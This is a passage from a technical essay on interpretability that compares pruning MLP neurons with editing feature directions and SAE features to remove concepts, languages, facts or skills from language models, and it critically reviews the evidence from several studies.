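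In another experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to stop Llama-2-7B from writing toxic comments. Deleting 0.5 per cent of its MLP neurons and 0.5 per cent of its attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5 per cent to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent. After a second deletion of the same size, the MMLU score dropped to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second deletion removed a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which would resemble the super weights described earlier.

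### Shifting activations instead of deleting neurons

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested selective pruning on school mathematics and Python coding in Gemma and Llama models. The method could remove mathematics and keep coding. It failed completely at removing coding while keeping mathematics, and the models wrote nonsense after losing 0.01 per cent of their neurons. Li and colleagues think this is probably because coding and mathematics share neurons.

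Critical neurons are a better explanation than neurons shared between coding and mathematics. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 MLP neurons, so 0.01 per cent is only about 35. If those neurons served just coding and mathematics, removing them should have left the model fluent in ordinary English. Sharing also doesn't easily explain why mathematics could be removed without destroying coding.

Li and colleagues also examined two neurons in a small Gemma model. Both were highly active on programming keywords, operators and parentheses, but also had positive activations on numbers. The researchers call the neurons "multi-functional", but code is full of numbers, so the neurons may have a single function related to formal notation.

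Their alternative to pruning, Neuron Adjust, shifts a neuron's value towards what is normal for the skill to be kept. It works on the neuron's input to the nonlinearity, or on the gate's input in a gated neuron. The researchers record this value, v, while the model performs each skill, and fit a normal distribution to each set of values. The distribution for the forgotten skill has mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and the one for the retained skill has μ_r and σ_r. If v is more likely under the retained skill's distribution, Neuron Adjust leaves it alone. Otherwise it usually replaces v with

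v′ = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f

The probability of making the replacement grows with how much better v fits the forgotten skill.

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 3 is typical of code and almost impossible for mathematics, so Neuron Adjust changes it to −0.5. A value of 0.2 fits mathematics better, so Neuron Adjust leaves it unchanged. Pruning would remove the neuron's contribution in both cases.

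Li and colleagues adjusted between 0.5 and 3 per cent of neurons. Adjusting more neurons increased forgetting and had little effect on MMLU, although the retained coding skill declined slightly. Languages were harder to separate. In Llama-3-8B, Neuron Adjust could remove English, Spanish or Hindi without much harm to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also greatly harmed at least one other language.

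Li and colleagues separated skills better when they looked at all the neurons together. In the last MLP layer of Llama-3-8B, they could draw a box in activation space that contained the activations for nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the coding questions. Their second method, Key Space Detection, returns an error message whenever the activations fall inside the box for a forbidden skill. On most tasks, it cut the target skill by over 80 per cent and other skills by less than 10 per cent. The method leaves the skill in the model, so its success reveals little about what individual neurons do. But it suggests that skills can share neurons and still produce distinct overall activation patterns.

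### Intervening on a range of activations

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) zeroes a neuron only when its activation is in the range typical of the target concept. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the neuron's average activation on examples of that concept. If a neuron averages 4 on sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, the method zeroes it when its activation is between 3 and 5.

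They compared this with zeroing the same neurons on every input. The task was to sort news articles (AG-News) or encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia) into categories. They chose the neurons with the highest activations for the target category, taking half of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Always zeroed: target | Always zeroed: other categories | Zeroed in range: target | Zeroed in range: other categories |
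|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87 | 16 | 85 | 6 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81 | 15 | 78 | 2 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93 | 66 | 94 | 48 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99 | 91 | 99 | 66 |

Zeroing the neurons only within a range affected the target category almost as much as always zeroing them, and it did less damage to other categories, although in Llama that damage was still severe. Llama's perplexity on general text also rose less with neurons chosen for AG-News, from 7.0 to 8.0 when they were zeroed only within the range, compared with 12.8 when they were always zeroed.

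The success of such methods suggests that the same neuron serves several uses. If a neuron mattered only to sports news, preserving its activations on business news would bring no benefit. Since preserving them does help, the model must be using those values for something else. The same reasoning applies to Neuron Adjust, which preserves values typical of the retained skill.

But a neuron with only one function could show the same benefit. If its normal activation on other text isn't zero, like that of the French neuron described earlier, always zeroing it disrupts the model's processing of that text, while zeroing it only within the range does not. Haider and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing activations with an average instead of zero. This raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 points when applied to every input, more than zeroing did, but by less than 0.7 points when restricted to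 the range. Another constant might still have done less harm. The range method also changes fewer activations, so a fair control would change the same number of activations, chosen without regard to the concept.

Another problem is that Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output vector, not an MLP neuron. Those coordinates are largely arbitrary, so a typical feature should involve many of them even without superposition. They also found that over 60 per cent of the most active coordinates were the same for positive and negative film reviews, but this is weak evidence that the coordinates have unrelated uses. Two random sets, each containing 30 per cent of the coordinates, would share only about 30 per cent of their members, but a coordinate that is large on all text would appear in both lists.

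### Language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are active mainly in one or two languages. For each neuron, they measured the fraction of tokens in each language on which it was active, rescaled these fractions to add up to one, and computed

LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the rescaled fraction for language k. LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. With seven languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them has a LAPE of 1.95. One that is active on 60 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each other language has a LAPE of about 0.75. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest values, leaving out neurons that were rarely active in every language.

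When they zeroed the neurons for one language, perplexity rose mainly in that language, and they describe the effects on other languages as negligible. The side effects were much larger in their test of written answers. GPT-4 graded Llama-2-70B's answers from 1 to 10, and the intact model averaged between 2.9 and 4.3 depending on the language. The table gives the points lost after zeroing.

| Neurons zeroed | Loss in that language | Average loss in the other five | Largest loss in another language |
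|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | French, 0.63 |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | Spanish, 1.22 |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | French, 1.62 |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | Spanish, 1.02 |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | French, 1.09 |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | Chinese, 1.09 |

In three of the six cases, another language lost more points than the target language. Zeroing random neurons barely changed the average score but moved scores for single languages by up to 0.26 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

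Some of the damage occurs because related languages share neurons. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share characters. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) also found more overlap within language families. But zeroing the Vietnamese neurons still lowered the French score by a full point, even though the two languages are unrelated.

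Removing one language's neurons may do more damage to languages that share its alphabet. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered scores in French, Spanish and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet, by 0.86 points on average, but lowered scores in Chinese and Japanese by only 0.25. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the alphabet by rewriting Hindi and other languages in Latin letters. The neurons that LAPE then identified were almost entirely different from those for the original script, even in larger models that handled the rewritten text well. Rewritten Hindi didn't share its neurons with English either. Shuffling the words of a sentence, by contrast, left many of the neurons the same. These results fit an example from Tang and colleagues, in which a model with its Simplified Chinese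 neurons turned off answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English.

Verma and colleagues also found that perplexity can improve even when a model loses a language. When they replaced the activations of certain Hindi neurons with their averages on English, perplexity fell by 69 per cent because the model had switched to fluent English, not because its Hindi had improved.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested whether LAPE neurons affect Llama-2-7B's accuracy on exams. It compared these neurons with ones chosen by relevance, a score that traces the model's output back through the network and assigns each neuron a share of it. The table shows percentage accuracy after zeroing neurons chosen for Vietnamese or an equal number of random ones.

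| Neurons zeroed | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Chosen by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Zeroing the LAPE neurons had less effect than zeroing random ones. A neuron can be active mainly in Vietnamese without being necessary for answering Vietnamese questions, especially when the answer is a single letter. But zeroing LAPE neurons also had little effect on written answers, unlike in Tang and colleagues' results. The difference might be due to the smaller model, whose answers scored only 1.9 to 3.2 out of 10 before any neurons were zeroed and so had little room to get worse.

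Zeroing the neurons chosen by relevance lowered scores in English and Chinese as well as Vietnamese. Le and Li write that zeroing such neurons preserves other languages "to a substantial extent", but the English score lost about half of its margin over the 25 per cent expected from guessing on these four-option exams, and the Chinese score lost about two-thirds.

### Other explanations for the damage

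Pruning may damage a retained capability because that capability depends on the one removed. Programs contain English names and comments, so removing features for English would harm coding even if every neuron had a single function. Such damage therefore doesn't establish that individual neurons have several unrelated functions, let alone that the model uses superposition. The dependence may run in only one direction, which is a reason to remove each capability separately and measure the effect on the other.

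Removing the same capability by another method is also a useful control. If a model gets worse at mathematics however its coding ability is removed, its mathematics probably depends on coding. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced a model's success rate on a set of Python problems from 57 per cent to zero while preserving its mathematical ability. This suggests that the two skills are separable. However, the training included mathematics problems to protect that skill, so the model may have learned to compensate.

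Measured collateral damage also depends on which retained examples are tested. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did the most damage to examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set. Overlapping feature directions would produce this pattern, but so would a neuron with one function that related examples share. Bystander tests should therefore include both closely related and unrelated capabilities. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that a benchmark can't distinguish retention from collateral damage unless it has a fine-grained boundary between what to forget and what to retain.

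The scores may also select general-purpose neurons. Selective pruning scores a neuron only by the ratio of its activity on the two datasets, so a neuron that averages 3 on code and 1 on other text gets nearly the same score as one that averages 0.03 and 0.01. But if their output vectors have the same length, deleting the more active neuron removes 100 times as much from the residual stream on other text. The ratio therefore gives little protection against deleting critical neurons.

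Matched random controls can reveal this problem. In Le and Li's experiment, zeroing the neurons chosen for Vietnamese lowered the English score by 10.6 points, compared with 0.9 for random neurons. The damage to English therefore depended on which neurons were zeroed, not just how many. Those neurons may support general processing or something that English and Vietnamese both need. Testing arithmetic and code as well, with random neurons matched for activation size, would help distinguish between these explanations.

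Sparing general-purpose neurons can reduce the damage. *Forget-It-All* (2026) prunes image generators to remove several concepts at once. Keeping a small portion of the neurons that were not specific to any concept markedly improved image quality without weakening the forgetting, so some of the earlier damage had come from unnecessary deletions.

Removing many neurons shifts activations throughout the network. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* uses "noise" to mean the damage from pushing a model into unfamiliar states. Zeroing half of a layer, as Haider and colleagues did in GPT-2, should cause more of this damage than zeroing a few neurons. Scores calculated on the intact model also become unreliable after large removals. When Pochinkov and Schoots calculated the scores only once, accuracy on code sometimes rose as they deleted more neurons late in pruning. The early part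 of a pruning curve is therefore better evidence about what neurons do than the later part, particularly if the result holds for several replacement values.

If the damage remained after all these controls, it would show that unrelated capabilities share neurons. As with single neurons, establishing superposition would also require ruling out that the features are perpendicular but don't line up with neurons. One way to test this is to remove the capability's directions instead of the neurons and check whether the damage remains.

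Newer unlearning methods increasingly target directions instead of neurons. *CRISP* (2025) uses SAE features, and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) first locates the components a capability depends on, then removes a small set of directions within them. This second method preserved other abilities substantially better than methods that adjust weights throughout the model, and the removed capability returned more slowly when the model was retrained. Strong retraining still restored part of the capability, so a low score on the forget set doesn't guarantee that it is gone.

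## Removing one concept: neurons compared with feature directions

If pruning a capability's neurons harms other capabilities because they share those neurons, removing the capability's direction should do less harm. Several studies have tried both methods on the same model and measured the effects on the target capability and on others in the same way. Their results mostly favour removing directions. But two compare directions with residual-stream coordinates, which are not MLP neurons, and the results have other possible explanations.

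### Changing a city's country

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested methods for changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

Suppose researchers want to make Llama-2-7B treat Paris as a Japanese city without changing its other attributes. They run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the part of the residual stream thought to hold the country. They then run the model on a question about Paris and, at the last token of the city's name, replace that part with the recorded values. This is called an interchange intervention. If it works, the model gives Japan as the country of Paris, but still places the city in Europe and completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

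The benchmark uses two scores:

Cause = share of questions about the target attribute that now get the new answer

Iso = share of questions about the other attributes that still get the original answer

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. If Paris's country changed to Japan and its language changed to Japanese, but the other four attributes stayed the same, Cause would be 100 per cent, Iso 80 per cent and the overall score 90 per cent.

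Doing nothing would score zero on Cause and 100 on Iso, for an overall score of 50. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo would also score 50. In practice, doing nothing should score about 48, because the model answers about 95 per cent of the original questions correctly. A method therefore has to score well above 48 to be useful.

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which coordinates of the residual stream to replace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to replace. Both train on examples in which the target attribute should change. The multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also train on examples in which the other attributes should stay the same. PCA and the SAE find directions without labels, and a classifier then picks the ones that predict the attribute. RLAP looks for directions that a classifier needs to recognise the attribute.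 The table shows results for entities that were not in the training data.

| Method | What it replaces | Cause, country | Iso, country | Overall score, all attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions found without labels | 58.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 |
| SAE | Dictionary features | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 |
| RLAP | Directions a classifier needs | 55.8 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| DBM | Coordinates | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
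| MDBM | Coordinates | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| DAS | Directions | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| MDAS | Directions | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 |

With the same training examples, directions scored higher overall than coordinates. DAS beat DBM by 4.3 points and MDAS beat MDBM by 6.4. On questions with familiar entities but new wording, the leads grew to 7.5 and 11.7 points.

For the country attribute, however, DAS did more collateral damage than DBM, preserving 30.1 per cent of the other answers compared with DBM's 44.8 per cent. The directions DAS learned also carried much information about Tokyo besides its country, and its training did nothing to discourage this. Directions did less damage than neurons here only when training also penalised changes to the other answers, as in MDAS, which preserved 82.7 per cent.

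The SAE's overall score of 48.6 is about what one would get without editing the model. Averages can also hide a failure to change the target. When MDAS was applied to the past tense of unfamiliar verbs, it preserved 88.4 per cent of the other answers but changed the past tense in only 1.2 per cent of cases.

The "direction" for a country is a large set of directions. Huang and colleagues tried sets of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the larger sets scored higher for most attributes. Replacing more dimensions usually changed the target attribute more often but also damaged other attributes more.

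Some side effects remained with every supervised method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. These side effects also occurred when editing directions, so they can't come only from editing individual activation coordinates. Iso also counts some reasonable inferences as damage. If an edit moved a European city to Japan, a model that inferred continent from country would also change the continent, and Iso would penalise that change.

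We can infer little about MLP neurons from MDAS's lead over MDBM in the residual stream. Coordinates there are largely arbitrary, so directions should do better even without superposition, as in the rotated layer described earlier.

### Suppressing one category

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compared SAE features with coordinates of the last layer's output. They used Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five classification tasks, such as sorting news articles into world, sports, business and science.

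They first measured how well each unit's activations distinguish the categories. For each unit, they estimated the distribution of its activations in every category and computed

separability = √(D / log₂ k), where D = H(mixture) − average H(category)

Here k is the number of categories, H is entropy in bits, and the mixture gives each category equal weight. A unit that has the same distribution in every category scores 0, and one whose distributions don't overlap scores 1.

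Suppose there are only two categories, sports and business articles, and a unit's activation is always either high or low. If it is high on 90 per cent of sports articles and 10 per cent of business articles, the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit and each category's distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The separability is √(1 − 0.47), or 0.73. If the unit is high on 60 per cent of sports articles and 40 per cent of business articles, the separability is only 0.17.

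On the news articles, the average separability in Gemma was 0.37 for coordinates and 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. SAE features also scored higher on the other four tasks. Part of this lead may come from a rule that gives a unit the maximum score if it is active for only one category. A feature active on a single sports article could then count as perfectly separable. Coordinates are active on all inputs, so the rule never applies to them.

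The researchers then tried to make the models fail at recognising one category. Full masking sets the units most active for that category to zero. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), instead reduces each activation according to how characteristic it is of the target category. For an activation x, it computes

π = p(x | target) / sum of p(x | category) over all categories

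and replaces x with (1 − π)x. It leaves x alone if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unit's average for the target.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 4, and the probability density of this value is 0.6 for sports articles, 0.1 for business, 0.05 for world news and 0.05 for science. If sports is the target, π is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and APP reduces the activation to 1. If the value were equally likely in all four categories, π would be 0.25 and APP would reduce the activation only to 3. The range method from the previous section would set the activation to zero in both cases, because it uses only the target's distribution.

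The table shows results for Gemma with the 65,000-feature SAE, which has about 93 features active at a time. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, and "others" is the average over the remaining categories.

| Task | Units | Full masking: target | Full masking: others | Full masking: rise in perplexity | APP: target | APP: others | APP: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
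| News topics | Coordinates | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| News topics | SAE features | 67.4 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Parts of speech | Coordinates | 71.0 | 59.4 | 22.9 | 27.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Parts of speech | SAE features | 67.6 | 67.6 | 1.7 | 58.1 | 27.8 | 0.3 |
| Named entities | Coordinates | 25.9 | 12.5 | 23.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Named entities | SAE features | 55.3 | 17.1 | 3.0 | 54.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

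Fereidouni and colleagues scored each method by the drop for the target concept minus the average drop for the other concepts, measured in both accuracy and the model's confidence. On Gemma, the advantage of SAE features over coordinates depended on the suppression method. SAE features did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons with full masking, but in 38 of 40 with APP.

APP raised perplexity less than every other method in all 25 Gemma experiments. On coordinates, full masking raised perplexity by 10.9 to 23.6 points, and APP raised it by at most 0.6. AURA, which reduces all of a unit's activations by the same factor, raised it by 1.2 to 2.8 points. APP does less damage because it makes large reductions only to values that are much more common in the target category than in other categories.

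Subtracting the other categories' loss from the target's can favour a stronger intervention over a more specific one. With APP, the SAE's main advantage was a larger effect on the target, since the other categories lost less when the researchers used coordinates. On parts of speech, the other categories lost 0.18 points for every point the target lost with coordinates, and 0.48 points with SAE features. But on named entities, they lost 0.13 points with coordinates and 0.06 with SAE features. A fairer test would adjust the strength of each intervention until the target lost the same amount in both cases.

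These interventions took place just before the model's final prediction, so no later layer could filter out or magnify their effects. Removing a concept in the middle of the network might therefore give different results.

### Erasing facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared feature directions with MLP neurons in *The Knowledge Microscope*, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each fact, they selected knowledge neurons and SAE features, then removed each set. Removing the features lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85 per cent, roughly 1.9 times as much as zeroing the neurons. Removing the single most active feature lowered it by about 60 per cent, around three times as much as zeroing a single neuron.

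They also tested whether the features were more specific than the neurons. They chose facts from five relations and mixed them with other facts in varying proportions. The features associated with the five relations became more active as the share of these facts rose. The neurons' average activations were already well above zero with none of these facts in the mix, and rose little as the share increased. This suggests that the neurons are less specific, though a neuron with only one function can also have a normal activation above zero.

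Chen and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, then tried to erase the facts in two ways. The neuron method set the output vectors of the selected neurons to zero. FeatureEdit, their own method, found the largest entries in each selected feature's direction and set the corresponding individual weights in the down-projection to zero. The values below are approximate.

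| Measure | Neurons | FeatureEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about erased facts that the model fails | 65% | 80% |
| The same questions reworded | 25% | 70% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 20% | 70% |
| Rise in perplexity | 30% | 10% |

FeatureEdit erased more and did less damage, so a weaker edit alone can't explain its advantage, but its finer changes might. Zeroing a neuron's output vector removes thousands of weights, including ones that have little to do with the fact, whereas FeatureEdit can remove a few and keep the rest. A useful control would zero the same number of individual weights in the knowledge neurons' output vectors, chosen without an SAE. If this preserved unrelated facts equally well, the advantage would come from making smaller edits.

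FeatureEdit also uses a feature direction to choose individual weights to delete, rather than removing the direction itself. The result is good evidence that SAE features can help locate weights worth deleting, but weaker evidence that projecting out a feature would do less damage than zeroing neurons.

### Unlearning with SAE features

Choosing features instead of neurons doesn't guarantee few side effects. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This filter reduced the risk of counting lucky guesses as knowledge, and left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

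One SAE feature in the older model was active on text about evolution and natural selection. The researchers fixed its activation at different values whenever it was active, and checked the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. At about −10 the probability began to fall, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer the same high probability. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed over this range. Much lower values increased that loss by several orders of magnitude, although it remained small.

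Setting the feature to −20 changes the activations more than removing it does. If the feature has a strength of 5, removing it subtracts 5 times its direction from the activations, while fixing it at −20 subtracts 25 times that direction. The model's knowledge may still be intact in other features, but this large change may prevent the model from using it.

Farrell and colleagues then changed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer model and compared this with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that adjusts the weights to change the model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on Wikipedia text. For a similar amount of forgetting, the SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it seemed to raise the loss on general web text less. The study didn't include a neuron method, so it can't show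 whether editing neurons would have done worse.

They also tested whether the features' directions mattered. They kept the original features as detectors, but whenever one was active, they changed a randomly chosen feature instead. In the newer model, this made unlearning much less effective and increased the loss on general text. In the older model, the random directions worked about as well as the original ones, so the SAE was useful mainly for detecting when to intervene, much like the switches in ALOE and SCAN, the fact-editing methods described earlier.

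### Damage from the autoencoder

An SAE can also cause damage before anyone removes a feature, because replacing the original activations with its imperfect copy changes the model's behaviour. If ĥ is the rebuilt vector and f the strength of the feature with direction d, a simple ablation replaces h with ĥ − fd. The total change is then

h − (ĥ − fd) = fd + (h − ĥ)

The second term is the reconstruction error. Suppose the feature contributes a vector of length 2 to the activation, and the error has length 3. If the two are perpendicular, the total change has length 3.6, and more than two-thirds of its squared length comes from the error. Researchers can avoid this extra change by adding the error back, which leaves exactly h − fd.

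The ablations in *The Knowledge Microscope* replaced the activations with the rebuilt vector, so some of the 60 per cent drop from removing one feature may have come from reconstruction error. Zeroing neurons doesn't introduce this error. Rebuilding the activations without removing any feature would show how much of the drop the error caused. The erasure results don't have this problem, because FeatureEdit changes the model's own weights.

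Reconstruction error seems to have been a minor problem for the cities in RAVEL. When the SAE method targeted language, latitude, longitude or time zone, it preserved between 91 and 93 per cent of the other answers, and the unedited model answered about 97 per cent correctly. The error can therefore have lowered preservation by only a few points in those tests. The method scored badly on these attributes because it seldom changed the target.

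The DeepSeek model had a larger problem with perplexity. With APP, using SAE features raised it by 1.3 to 7.1 points, depending on the task, while using coordinates raised it by 0.03 to 0.27 points. Yet the SAE features were usually better at suppressing the target category while preserving the others. On named entities, accuracy fell by 58.1 points for the target category and 1.4 points for the others, but perplexity rose by 3.4 points. Most of the damage would not have shown up in the accuracy scores alone. If the starting perplexity was measured without the SAE, reconstruction error could explain some of the rise. Otherwise, suppressing the features must have caused it.

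### Labels and steering with neurons

MDAS and MDBM were trained on the same labels, so neither had the advantage that a direction trained on labelled examples has over a neuron simply found in the model. But MDAS had about 2.1 million adjustable numbers for its 512 directions, while MDBM had only 4,096, one for each coordinate in its mask. Some of MDAS's lead may come from this greater flexibility, though the tests on unfamiliar cities make it unlikely that it succeeded just by memorising examples.

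In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models using the output vectors of MLP neurons, without training or labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and a tool for interpreting output vectors. Shone and Dunlap found that this steering worked about as well as trained methods.

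This result weakens the case for training a direction when a suitable neuron already exists. It also suggests that some individual neurons write recognisable concepts to the residual stream, which would be unlikely if every output vector were an arbitrary mixture of features.

But steering with a neuron's output vector is an intervention on a direction, because the researcher, not the neuron's activation, determines when to add the vector and how strongly. The neuron could respond to several unrelated things and still have a useful output vector. As with the sentiment neuron, good steering doesn't imply that zeroing the neuron would remove the concept or leave everything else unchanged.

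Neurons did less well at detecting harmful text. They generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If a method intervenes only when it detects its target, a poor detector would cause it to miss the target or act on unrelated text.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A method can therefore seem specific because it blocks a narrow set of questions, even though the concept is still in the model.

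### One direction with several effects

A direction may not have a single meaning either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector to produce a different behaviour at each of four strengths. At one strength, for example, the vector steers the model only towards writing with negative sentiment. If the direction stood for one feature, increasing the strength should only have made the same behaviour more pronounced.

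Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced its own behaviour, but whose sum produced a third, unrelated one. Removing two concepts together could likewise have side effects that don't appear when each is removed alone.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they may not resemble the directions a model uses. He replies to this objection that SAE features and differences between average activations are no more natural than his vectors, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. He argues that anyone who considers his vectors unnatural should give a definition of "natural" that excludes them.

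Hewitt's reply is a persuasive warning against trusting a direction just because it steers well, but it doesn't establish how often directions found in other ways have several meanings. Training can search thousands of dimensions for a vector with unusual effects, and such vectors can exist even if most features behave simply over their normal range. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

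The strength of an intervention matters more as a result. When Farrell and colleagues set the feature for evolution and natural selection to zero, they saw no noticeable effect, but setting it to −20 changed the model's answer. The feature's highest activation on the hazardous questions was 10.9, so −20 was far outside its normal range. A bystander test at one strength may not predict the side effects at another. Interchange interventions are safer in this respect because they use values from real text, although they still combine values from one input with the rest of the activations from another, such as Tokyo's values with the activations for Paris.

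Hewitt's result weakens the assumption that a direction has one meaning, but it gives no reason to prefer neurons. Fixing a neuron's activation at an extreme value could also produce a different behaviour from the one the neuron normally supports.

### How much of the advantage remains

The evidence is strongest that trained directions work better than coordinates of the residual stream. This advantage holds with equal labels and on entities the methods had not seen, and reconstruction error can't explain it because MDAS doesn't use an SAE. The evidence for SAE features is weaker. They did no better than leaving the model alone in RAVEL's overall ranking, and in the DeepSeek model they damaged general text more than coordinates did.

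It is less certain that directions also have an advantage over MLP neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* found a large difference in collateral damage, but FeatureEdit's finer changes could account for much of it. ROME also did better than knowledge-neuron edits, which favours directions, but it differs from those edits in other ways too. Li and Subramani, however, found that sets of MLP neurons could be quite specific to a task. Directions probably do less damage when a concept is spread over many neurons, as the earlier calculations predict, but we can't tell from these studies how much less.

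A more direct test would apply RAVEL's methods to the activations inside an MLP layer. Researchers could train a mask over the neurons and a set of directions on the same examples, replace the same number of dimensions with each, and adjust both methods until they changed the model's answer about a city's country equally often. If the directions preserved the continent and language better, the country feature would not align with individual neurons. They would also have to measure how much the directions for different attributes overlap, to distinguish superposition from a rotation.

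## How many neurons or features it takes to control one behaviour

Researchers can also compare neurons with feature directions by counting how many of each they must change to control one behaviour. The count matters because changing more neurons or features can disturb more of their other uses. In a layer with ten times as many features as neurons, zeroing an average neuron removes ten features' worth of readout, as calculated earlier, so zeroing 100 neurons removes 1,000 features' worth.

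### Keeping or removing the top-ranked units

A circuit is a set of units, such as neurons or SAE features, that together produce a behaviour. To find one, researchers choose a score m for the behaviour and rank all units by their effect on it. For the grammar of "The parents are", m could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A unit's effect is the change in m when that unit alone takes the value it has on "The parent". Testing every unit separately would be slow, so researchers usually estimate the effect from a gradient:

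effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation on "The parents" and a′ its activation on "The parent". The researchers then keep only the top k units, setting all others to their averages, or do the reverse. This gives two scores:

faithfulness = (m with only the top k kept − m with all ablated) / (m intact − m with all ablated)

completeness = (m with only the top k ablated − m with all ablated) / (m intact − m with all ablated)

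A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every unit is ablated. If m is 4.2 when only the circuit is kept, faithfulness is 0.8. If m is 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.1.

The two scores can differ. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the plural verb, keeping only one of them gives perfect faithfulness, but removing that one changes nothing because the other still produces the verb. Completeness therefore matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an older, stricter requirement that the circuit and the full model give similar outputs whichever parts a researcher removes from both.

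Both scores leave out units that the behaviour needs but that don't distinguish the two sentences. A neuron with the same activation on singular and plural subjects already has its average value, so ablating it has no effect, even if the model couldn't form a sentence without it. A small circuit for agreement contains the units the model needs to choose between two verb forms, which are far fewer than it needs to write the sentence.

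### Subject–verb agreement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four types of sentence. In one type, the model is given "The secretaries near the cars" and has to assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They ranked units with integrated gradients, the technique Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The difference was larger in Gemma-2-2B, with about 500 features compared with 50,000 neurons. Eliminating the behaviour required ablating only a few features in either model, but hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

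These numbers do not necessarily mean that grammatical number is spread over many neurons, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a model's activations, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. In a 2024 version of the paper, they describe these neurons as coming from the MLPs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. As in the RAVEL tests of city attributes, most of these coordinates have no special status, so one would expect to need many of them even without superposition.

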